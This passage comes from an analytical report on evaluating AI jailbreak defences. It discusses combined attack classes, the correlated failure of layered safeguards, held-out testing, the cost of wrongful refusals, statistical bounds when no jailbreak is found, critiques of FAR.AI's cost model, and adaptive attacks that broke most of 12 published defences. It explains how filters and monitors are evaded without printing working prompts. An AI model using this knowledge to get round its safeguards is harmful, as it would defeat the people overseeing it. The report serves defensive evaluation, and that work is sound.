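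Security Cube (Xu et al.) makes a weak class easiest to see because it reports results for every attack on every model. The average attack success rates were similar, at 23.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the most successful attack worked 79.5% of the time on the Claude model and 64.0% on the Gemini model. These models date from early 2025, so the figures are more useful for comparing measures than for judging current systems.

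### Why blocking each class does not block their combinations

Testing each of FAR.AI's 67 primitives alone takes 67 tests, but the primitives form 2,211 pairs and 47,905 groups of three. FAR.AI's rules for combining them allow 1,807 of the pairs, before excluding pairs that don't fit together. Testing the primitives alone does not establish how a safeguard will handle the pairs.

A safeguard that blocks two techniques separately may fail when they are combined, partly because it has several layers. Suppose an encoding always gets past the input filter, but the model refuses 99% of encoded requests. A persuasive story makes the model comply 80% of the time, but the filter stops 99% of such stories. Each technique alone succeeds about 1% of the time or less. If an attacker encodes the story and both techniques keep their effect, the combination succeeds 80% of the time. In practice the techniques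 may interfere with each other, for instance because the model misreads the encoded story, so only testing them together can show how often the combination succeeds.

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a defence trained on certain combinations of basic operations and tested against attacks built from other combinations. The training improved its performance on the unseen combinations, but how much depended on which attacks were used for training. A developer therefore cannot assume that training on any set of combinations will protect equally well against the rest.

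Developers face the mirror image of this problem when they combine safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that the same attack gets past two layers:

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that an attack gets past each layer alone, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two failures. If each layer lets through 20% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, both fail on 4% of attacks. If the correlation is 0.5, both fail on 12%.

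Security Cube's results suggest that some pairs of defences would cover each other's weak spots. CircuitBreaker stopped 86% of the other-language attacks, which Hidden State Guard mostly missed, and 63% of the multi-turn attacks. If adding one did not weaken the other, the pair would block at least 63% in the worst case, compared with 20% or 23% for either alone. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, more attacks got through than the separate measurements had predicted, in every case with enough data to tell.

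The strength of a single layer depended on the class of attack. A guard model, which classifies prompts and answers, cut the success rate of one automated search from 74% to 3%. A second class of attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with only a thirtieth of the search budget. Testing only the first class would have made the guard look about six times as strong.

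### Testing on a class that the defence has not seen

A high block rate on known classes may mean that a safeguard recognises harmful intent in general, or only that its developer trained it on those classes. To distinguish the two, a developer can train the safeguard on all but one class and test it on the one left out. Repeating this for each class gives a block rate for attacks that were new to the safeguard. This is the most informative test on known attacks for judging how the safeguard will handle future classes, because those will also be missing from its training data.

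Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly, since no fixed defence had held up for long. They tested five kinds of defence against six attack strategies, giving each defence one successful example per strategy. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar prompts per strategy, which the team used to adapt the defences. The best defence, a fine-tuned input classifier, reduced attack success by 99.6% on new prompts from the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of those strategies.

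The 93.6% is encouraging for a developer who has to respond to a new jailbreak within hours. It is also limited evidence about combinations, since some of the altered versions added an encoding or misspellings to a strategy the classifier had already seen. But the classifier had an example of every strategy, so the result does not show how it would handle a new class. The approach also requires the developer to notice the first successful attack, and Peng and colleagues assume the developer can do this by checking answers afterwards.

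Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise jailbreak prompts, each time leaving one of five attack classes out of the training data.

| Class left out of training | Prompts missed |
|---|---|
| Posing as a superior model | 0% |
| Claiming a privileged mode | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbreak | 4% |
| Role-play | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | 8% |

When the training data included all classes, the classifier missed 1.7%. The first three classes in the table belong to the same larger group, so the classifier was trained on close relatives of each. Ethical appeal, which the team considers the most distinct class, had the most misses. The classifier could do considerably worse against a truly new mechanism. Hawkins and colleagues also used another classifier to sort most of the prompts. It was just over 80% accurate, so some examples of a "held-out" class probably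 stayed in the training data.

More recent defences use few jailbreaks in training, or none. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports that a version trained only on plainly worded harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% for a version also trained on two classes of jailbreak. If this holds more widely, a developer may not need a complete list of attacks to build a good defence. However, both figures are averages, so either version could still fail against a particular class.

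*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) introduced MTK, a detector that compares the model's internal response to a prompt with its responses to known harmless and harmful requests. Its developers used no real jailbreaks, so every class was new to it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, later tested MTK on 12 classes. On Llama-3-8B, it caught 74% of attacks on average and more than 95% in two classes, but only 0.2% in a class of attacks that add a specially chosen string to the request.

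Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced some of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling the class it missed. Detection of that class on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 classes fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral-7B, the same change lowered detection of the target class from 44% to 32% and the average for the others from 47% to under 10%. A developer that patches one class therefore has to retest all the others.

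The similarity of the classes matters as much as the method. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from held-out families. But all of those attacks were attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, which is a narrower goal than getting the many kinds of harmful help that jailbreaks are used for. A tester should hold out related classes together and publish the result for each, since an average would again hide the result for the most unusual one.

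### The cost in refused harmless requests

Any safeguard can reach 100% on all three coverage measures by refusing everything. A developer can also raise the block rate for every class by lowering a classifier's threshold, without making the classifier any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows how much this affected MTK on Llama-2-7B in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues.

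| How the team set the threshold | Harmless user prompts flagged | Attacks caught, average of 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| To flag 5% of tidy instructions from a research data set | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| To flag 5% of real users' prompts | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| To flag 1% of real users' prompts | 1.4% | 12.5% |

The 96.5% is misleading without the middle column. The threshold flagged about 5% of the tidy instructions, but almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts, which are written differently. A developer who checked only the tidy instructions might not notice the problem. When the team set the threshold to flag 1% of real users' prompts, none of the four detectors that read a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

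Even a 1% rate of wrongful refusals is high for a large service. If 100 of a million requests are jailbreak attempts, a safeguard that blocks 95% of attacks and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests stops 95 attacks and turns away about 10,000 legitimate requests. Adding layers increases wrongful refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards separately and predicted that together they would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the combination refused 83%. Some of the test requests were chosen to look suspicious, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

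Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this zone the "safety margin". If a jailbreak makes a harmful request look somewhat more innocent, the classifiers may then still block it. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

For computer security, Anthropic divides requests into four groups. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as developing malware, and high-risk work, such as writing exploits, which professionals also do legitimately. It expects to allow many low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, but still blocks a large fraction of them. It intends to allow benign work, such as debugging, and regards any blocks there as probable false positives caused by the margin.

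The margin makes successful attacks harder to count. When Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, several weaker models could find the same ones, so Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor. A tester who counted every request inside the margin as harmful would record a failure even though the attacker had gained almost nothing. The filter that Anthropic added before restoring access blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms. That figure covers only one technique and is little evidence of how well the filter blocks other classes.

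At launch, the safety margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The company says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no block rates from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier became more accurate or some protection was lost. Diversion makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer, though from a less capable model.

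Some researchers combine missed attacks and false alarms into one score. *DecipherGuard* (2025) ranks filters this way, and found that ten types of jailbreak cut the block rate of OpenAI's moderation filter from 77% to 39%. Such a score fixes in advance how many false alarms one blocked attack is worth, which a hospital and a games company would probably judge differently. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem for their best defence by adjusting its threshold until it refused as many harmless requests as the original system, so any remaining difference in block rates came from better recognition of attacks. Other testers could do the same, using real users' requests to set the threshold and reporting the block rate for each attack class at that setting.

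## What can be inferred when few attacks or none are found

Finding no universal jailbreak limits how common they can be, but doesn't prove that none exists. FAR.AI's two searches found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and participants in Anthropic's first bounty found none in over 3,000 hours. How tight the limit is depends on how many attempts the testers made, how they chose them, and how reliably they would have noticed a success.

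### The rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of the variants in a pool are universal jailbreaks. A variant drawn at random fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To get an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, a tester looks for the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

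When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

FAR.AI drew 1,000 random variants, so the upper limit on the share of variants that are universal jailbreaks is 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a pool of 100 million variants, up to about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. The table shows how likely such a search is to find nothing.

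| Universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million | Share of the pool | Chance that 1,000 random draws find none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 300,000 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.004% |

The search is therefore strong evidence that neither model is as weak as Gemini 3.1 Pro, on which 1.8% of random variants were universal, but it is very weak evidence that 10,000 universal jailbreaks don't exist. Drawing ten times as many variants would lower the limit by a factor of ten, which helps little when the pool is this large. If only one of 100 million variants were universal, a tester would have to run 95 million of them to be 95% sure of finding it.

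The limit is also an average over the pool. FAR.AI divided its draws evenly among 23 core strategies, so each strategy had only about 43 variants, and the limit for any single strategy is about 7%. If one in 15 variants of a particular strategy were universal, the search would have found none of them about 5% of the time. An attacker who favoured that strategy would need about 15 tries on average to find one.

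### Successes that the test would have missed

The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to jailbreak testing, because the rule of three limits the share of variants that the test would count as successful, which may be smaller than the share that work. If the test recognises a universal jailbreak with probability *d*, the upper limit on the share that work rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*nd*).

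For FAR.AI's funnel, *d* can be well below 1. A variant that works on exactly 75% of requests in an area has about a 54% chance of passing all three stages, which raises the limit for such variants from 0.3% to about 0.55%. The judge's errors could matter more. If its misses were random, at the rate measured in biology, a jailbreak that always works would pass the last stage only about 8% of the time. The limit for biology would then be almost 4%, or nearly four million variants in a pool of 100 million. The real figure is probably lower, because the misses are probably not random.

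### From random draws to hours of human work

The same calculation works for time if universal jailbreaks are found at a constant average rate. The probability of finding none in *T* hours at a rate of *λ* per hour is e<sup>−*λT*</sup>, which equals 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*. If none are found in 3,000 hours, the upper limit on the rate is about one per 1,000 hours.

This figure assumes that every hour had the same chance of success and that the hours were a random sample of the hours future attackers will spend. Neither assumption is likely to hold. An attacker's hundredth hour differs from the first because by then they know which ideas partly work. Suppose one person needs 100 hours of continuous effort to develop a jailbreak. If 300 people search for ten hours each, nobody will find it, but ten people who search for 300 hours each might. The rule of three gives the same limit for both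 searches because each totals 3,000 hours.

Counting people avoids part of this problem. None of the roughly 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty succeeded, so we can be 95% confident that at most about 1.6% of similar people would succeed with similar effort. That could still be 160 people out of 10,000. The limit is much looser for the most skilled people. If only 20 of the participants were experts, the success rate among experts could be as high as 14%, even assuming the bounty attracted a representative sample of them.

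In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described a related problem for safety-critical software. Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. They also pointed out that if engineers know only that a system has run for *T* hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *T* hours without failing. By the same reasoning, if a bounty runs for 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, there is roughly a 50% chance that another 3,000 hours of the same kind would produce one.

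### Using what testers already know

Testers usually know more than the number of failed attempts, and ignoring that other knowledge can give a very loose limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, although the older agent's known risk was only 0.15%. They therefore started with a prior, a probability distribution for the risk before the new data. Its mean was 0.15%, with a 95% probability that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit fell to 0.11%.

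FAR.AI's expert used knowledge of jailbreaks to choose 500 variants, and none was universal on Claude Fable 5, so at most 0.6% of the variants this expert would choose should be universal. On the two weaker models, the expert's hit rate was at least 12 times that of random search. If the same were true on Claude Fable 5, at most 0.05% of the pool could be universal, which would lower the limit from 300,000 variants to 50,000. That assumption is uncertain because the expert learned what works on other models, and Anthropic's safeguards may be best at blocking those same techniques.

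A tester can't avoid such judgements by choosing a "neutral" prior. Winkler and colleagues show that the standard neutral priors disagree when the count is zero. After 1,000 failed attempts, a uniform prior gives an upper limit of 0.30%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.19%.

They also warn against using a cautious limit in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate was lower, which raised the chance to 5.3%, so the cautious limit had made the disorder seem less likely.

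Adding several upper limits together also produces an overly cautious total, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. No random variant was universal in any of FAR.AI's five areas, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% both for the share of the pool that is universal in each area and for the share that is universal in at least one. Adding the five separate limits would raise the latter to 1.5%.

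### Estimating how many classes remain unseen

If testers have found some jailbreaks, they can estimate how many classes they missed from the number of times each class appeared. Ecologists estimate the number of undiscovered species this way, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Its main hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample hold almost all the information about the undiscovered ones. If many jailbreak classes have appeared only once, testers have probably missed others, but if every class has appeared dozens of times, they probably haven't missed a common one.

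The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, makes this precise. It estimates the probability that the next observation will belong to a new class as

*U* = *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

where *n* is the number of observations and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of classes seen exactly once. Suppose a bounty receives 100 successful reports, and four classes appear in one report each. The estimated chance that the next successful report will reveal a new class is 4/100, or 4%. To see why, take one report at random out of the 100. Its class is missing from the other 99 only if it was one of the four that appeared once, and the chance of picking one of those is 4%. At that rate, the bounty would need about 25 more successful reports to reveal a new class.

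A 4% share is not necessarily negligible, because it describes the attacks that people submitted while all the known classes still worked. Once the developer has blocked every class in the 100 reports, any further success must come from a class that was not among them.

To estimate how many classes exist, ecologists often use Chao1:

*S* ≥ *S*<sub>seen</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub>² / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>)

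Here *S*<sub>seen</sub> is the number of classes found and *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number seen exactly twice. If the 100 reports cover 12 classes, of which four appear once and two appear twice, the estimate is 12 + 16/4 = 16. When all classes are equally common, the added term is close to the expected number of unseen classes. When some are much rarer than others, as is likely for jailbreaks, the true number tends to be higher, so the result is best treated as a minimum. The estimate is also noisy, and would have been 20 if one of the two classes seen twice had appeared a third time.

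Capture–recapture compares what two teams found independently. If one team finds *n*<sub>1</sub> classes, another finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* are in both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

Suppose the first team finds ten classes and the second finds eight, with four in common. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so it seems to find about 40% of all the classes that exist. If its eight classes are 40% of the total, there are 20. Together the teams have found 14 different classes, which leaves about six undiscovered.

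The estimate is too low if the teams search in similar ways. Suppose there are 40 classes, 12 of them well known from public forums and papers, and each team finds nine of those 12 and one of the other 28. If their choices are otherwise independent, the lists will share about seven classes, and the formula gives 10 × 10 / 7, or about 14. Together the teams have found about 13 classes, so their work seems nearly finished even though about 27 remain unfound. Red-teamers who read the same papers and practise on the same models could easily produce this result. If the teams deliberately divide the work, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

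### When the estimates fail

All three estimates depend on counts of repeated finds, so organisers who want to estimate what remains need to record duplicates, even if they do not pay for them. If a bounty accepts only the first report of each class, every class appears once. Good–Turing then gives a 100% chance that the next report will be of a new class, and Chao1 requires division by zero. The results also depend on how the organisers define classes, since splitting a class found three times into three classes found once each adds three to *f*<sub>1</sub>.

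The search method must also stay roughly the same. Böhme's model assumes that the probability of finding each species does not change much during a test, but many fuzzers concentrate on inputs similar to those that have just led to a discovery. In one example, a fuzzer had run 70.5% of a program's statements after ten minutes, and the extrapolation predicted 71.7% after 15. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the program. Later in the same test, when discoveries had slowed, the predictions were usually within one percentage point. Human red-teamers change their methods even more than fuzzers, so one new idea can reveal several attack classes in a short time.

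Even a perfect estimate applies only to what the search could have found. Böhme notes that a fuzzer generating only small files gives no information about errors that large files trigger. Similarly, estimates from single-prompt attacks do not cover attacks that need a long conversation.

If nobody has found a successful attack, none of the three estimates works. Good–Turing becomes 0/0 because there are no successful reports, and capture–recapture does too because neither team has found a class. Chao1 relies on the numbers of classes seen once and twice, and both are zero. If a tester instead includes failed attempts in *n*, *f*<sub>1</sub> is still zero, so Good–Turing puts the chance of a new success at exactly zero, even after only ten attempts.

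Fuzzing research offers a way to estimate the risk of an undiscovered error even when no errors have been found. A fuzzer assigns every input to a species, for instance by the path it takes through the program, whether or not it triggers an error. An undiscovered error would belong to a new species, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new species as an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes such an error. A red team could similarly sort its failed attempts by the system's response, such as a block by the input filter, a refusal, or a partial answer that the output filter cut off. If five kinds of response appeared once each in 1,000 attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt would produce a new kind, including a first success, would be about 0.5%.

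This would use information that a count of successes leaves out, but it is harder to apply to language models than to ordinary software. Böhme requires either that the same input always produce the same species or that testers treat the source of randomness as part of the input. A chatbot may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Testers also have to decide which responses are different enough to count as new.

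### How FAR.AI calculates the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI also reports the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which Timm and colleagues calculate in two ways. One is the average cost, which is what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For random search, this was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, so it must have spent about $3,650 and $5,000 on them, respectively.

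The $58 figure is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates this by describing an attack that obtained harmful information in every area. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5.

The modelled cost estimates what an attacker would spend before finding one universal jailbreak in a given area. The estimate assumes that the attacker tries variants in random order, starting each with FAR.AI's first screen of eight requests. Variants that pass get a longer test of 103 requests, which includes the first eight. The attacker stops at the first variant that reaches a 75% success rate. Timm and colleagues chose 103 because, by their calculation, it is the smallest sample that distinguishes an 85% success rate from a 75% one with 80% power and a 5% risk of accepting a variant whose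 true rate is only 75%.

The formula multiplies four quantities:

Cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *R*

- *c* is the average price of one attempt, based on the text processed and the developer's prices.
- The brackets contain the average number of attempts per variant, where *s* is the share of variants that pass the first test.
- *V* / *W* is the expected length of the search. *V* is the number of variants in the pool, and *W* is the sum of their probabilities of passing both tests.
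- *R* is the redundancy factor, which increases the cost when the successful variants resemble each other. It comes from the effective number of distinct attacks.

*W* is roughly a count of the variants that work, because the probabilities change sharply near the threshold. A variant that succeeded on 80% of requests adds about 0.96 to *W*, and one that succeeded on 70% adds about 0.01.

Suppose each attempt costs ten cents, 7% of variants pass the first test, 40 of 1,000 variants work, and *R* is 2. The attacker makes 14.65 attempts per variant on average and expects to try 25 variants, so the formula gives 0.10 × 14.65 × 25 × 2, or about $73. Without the screen, every variant would need 103 attempts, and the total would be $515.

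The table gives the modelled costs in FAR.AI's report, with and without the eight-request screen.

| Area | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
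| Biology | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The modelled cost is much higher than the average cost for the same area. For cyber on Grok 4.5, it is $206, compared with an average of $24 in the launch post. Timm and colleagues prefer the model partly because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak. But with random draws, this makes little difference to the search length. If 63 of 1,000 variants work, the first success takes 15.6 tries on average, compared with 15.9 tries per success across all 1,000. The modelled attacker also makes about as many attempts on a promising variant as FAR.AI did, so the redundancy factor probably explains much of the gap.

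That factor does not belong in a model of random search, where similarity does not affect how soon the attacker succeeds. If ten of 1,000 variants work, the attacker needs 91 tries on average. If the ten were identical, *R* would be 10, and the formula would give a search length of 1,000 tries. But only 990 variants fail, so the attacker would succeed by the 991st try at the latest. Similarity would matter if the attacker used earlier failures to choose the next try, but the attacker in this model does not learn.

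### What the $14,200 bound means

When no variant works, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an almost infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues set *W* to 3, following the rule of three. For 1,000 random variants, the expected search is then about 333 tries. They report a cost of "over $14,200" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five areas, and for the other two models in biology.

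All 12 of these results are the same, which is odd because the formula includes the price of an attempt, and that price differs between models. A search of 333 variants with 103 attempts each would cost $14,200 if an attempt cost about 41 cents. But FAR.AI spent $3,650 on Grok 4.5, and the random search made 40,000 attempts in the first stage alone, so an attempt cost no more than about nine cents on average. At that price, the unscreened bound for biology on Grok 4.5 would be about $3,100.

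Screening should lower the bound further, but the report gives $14,200 with and without it. In the areas where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, screening cut the modelled cost by a factor of about five to 11. It should save even more against a strong model, because almost every variant fails the first test and takes only eight attempts instead of 103. If no unsuccessful variant passed that test, the bound would fall by a factor of almost 13, from $14,200 to about $1,100 at the same price per attempt. For biology on Grok 4.5, a screened search at nine cents per attempt might cost only a few hundred dollars.

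When Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested their assumptions by making the screen much stricter, requiring at least 85% success on the eight requests, the bound fell only to $12,500. This suggests that the difference arises because the calculation includes the cost of the long test for nearly every variant, even though few variants would reach that test if the model resisted all of them. They also found that changing the settings never altered the order of the models, which supports the ranking but not the dollar amount.

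Also, the lower bound from the rule of three applies only to the average cost of a search. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists, but a lucky attacker could spend much less. If 0.3% of variants work, an attacker has about a 63% chance of finding one within the expected 333 tries, and about a 10% chance within the first 33. So if the average cost were exactly $14,200, most attackers would spend less.

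These problems affect the claim that the cost of breaking the models varied more than a hundredfold. The launch post compares $58 with more than $14,000, a ratio of about 240, but the first figure is an average cost and the second is a modelled bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods this way can make comparisons incoherent. When both figures are modelled, the bound is about 139 times the cost for Grok 4.5 in chemistry and 69 times in cyber.

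Comparing the number of tries avoids the questions about price, screening and redundancy. Random search needed about 16 tries per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the lower bound for the two strongest models is 333. The data therefore support the conclusion that the strongest models require at least about 21 times as many tries as Grok 4.5 and six times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro, before allowing for sampling error in the finds on those two models. The real gap may be far larger. The pool may even contain no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, in which case this search would never find one, but 1,000 failed tries cannot establish that.

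FAR.AI acknowledges several other limits. Timm and colleagues say that the costs assume access to FAR.AI's tools and are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating what attackers would pay if they had to build their own tools. The launch post calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and describes the attacker behind the main figures as low-effort. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible.

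The bound applies only to someone who draws variants at random from FAR.AI's pool. An expert may choose better variants, and another attacker may use a technique that the pool does not contain. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI found nothing in its test. That jailbreak may not have met FAR.AI's 75% threshold. But if it used a technique outside the pool, FAR.AI could have run every variant in the pool without finding it.

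## Why results on fixed attacks fail against attackers who adapt

A tester who uses fixed attacks chooses them before seeing how the safeguard responds, while a real attacker can revise the attack after every failure. A safeguard that blocks every attack on the tester's list may therefore still fail against someone who studies it for a few hours.

### The gap between a list and an attacker

Let *s*(*a*, *D*) be the rate at which attack *a* succeeds against safeguard *D*. A test on a fixed list *L* can find the best attack on that list. An attacker can use the same attacks, but can also design new ones for this particular safeguard. If *B* is the set of all attacks that this person could build, including those on the list, then

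max<sub>*a*∈*L*</sub> *s*(*a*, *D*) ≤ max<sub>*a*∈*B*</sub> *s*(*a*, *D*)

A fixed test gives only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. Adding more attacks to the test helps only if they resemble those someone would design for this safeguard, and testers can hardly write such attacks before they know how the safeguard responds.

Feedback can also make a search much shorter. Suppose a jailbreak works only if the attacker makes the right choice in five places, with ten options in each. Only one combination in 100,000 works, so 1,000 random draws have about a 1% chance of including it. But if the system's responses reveal whether each choice is right, the attacker can settle one place at a time and needs at most 50 tries. Real safeguards reveal much less, but the example shows why the rule of three, which assumes random draws, gives no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker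 who learns from failures.

A good score can also come from fitting the safeguard to the test attacks. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions that each truly block 90% of attacks, and tests every version on the same 100 attacks. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically score about 95% by luck, and the developer will probably release that one. Training on the test attacks can create a much larger gap between the score and the true block rate. Testing on a class of attacks left out of training reveals some of this gap, but even those attacks come from people who did not have this safeguard in mind.

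### The record of re-tested defences

Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers, which mislabel pictures after small, deliberate changes. Athalye and colleagues (2018), Tramèr and colleagues (2020) and others re-examined defences that many teams had published. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Training against a fixed set of altered images did not help for long. Only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

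Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that the field has repeated the mistake with language models. Developers of defences often test them with prompts that worked on older models, or with general-purpose automated attacks run on small budgets. The team re-tested 12 recent defences using automated searches adapted to each one and a competition that drew over 500 participants. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

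| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | CircuitBreaker | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
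| Hidden check that the attacker should not know about | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

For three of these defences, the fixed and adaptive results come from the same public test of AI agents. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate against it. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient automated judge is unlikely to explain the difference.

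Xu and colleagues also tested CircuitBreaker in their Security Cube comparison, where it blocked 71% of attacks on average and 23% in the worst case. The other team's adaptive attack succeeded against it every time. Both teams used requests from the same test set, but they may not have used the same underlying model.

Keeping MELON's design secret protected it only slightly. Attackers who knew nothing about the design succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew it fully. Secrecy about safeguards may therefore help developers less than they hope, at least if attackers can try many prompts and see the responses.

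These percentages are weaker evidence about universal jailbreaks than they seem. Only two of the 12 tests, those of RPO and CircuitBreaker, were about jailbreaks. The other ten concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page so that an AI system acts against its user. An attacker may also have used a different prompt for each test case, so a 98% success rate does not mean that one jailbreak worked on 98% of requests.

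Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large amounts of computing power to test whether each defence could fail, not to measure how much computing an attack would need. In their view, a defence that fails after a day of computing on a cluster of processors does not provide the kind of security that cryptography does. A developer could accept this and still deploy the defence to delay attackers, but the study does not establish how long the delay would be.

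Most of the filters in the table are also small classifiers, much simpler than those protecting the leading commercial models. But *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an automated search by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks against two of the strongest deployed classifier systems.

### Two results on GPT-5.6 Sol

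In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in any of its five areas. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse on the same model in every round of its tests.

AISI's blog listed no separate report on these tests in late November, so the public account is OpenAI's. It is credible because a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own product's weaknesses, but it omits success rates, the number of jailbreaks and the total hours spent.

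| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Week of 13 July 2026 | Several rounds before the launch in July 2026 |
| Safeguards tested | Released version | Successive versions, which OpenAI changed between rounds |
| Areas | Cyber and four kinds of weapons | Cyber |
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed variants | Jailbreaks developed against the system |
| Access | Ordinary chat through the API | The monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels |
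| What the model had to do | Answer separate requests | Tasks that included long ones, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits |
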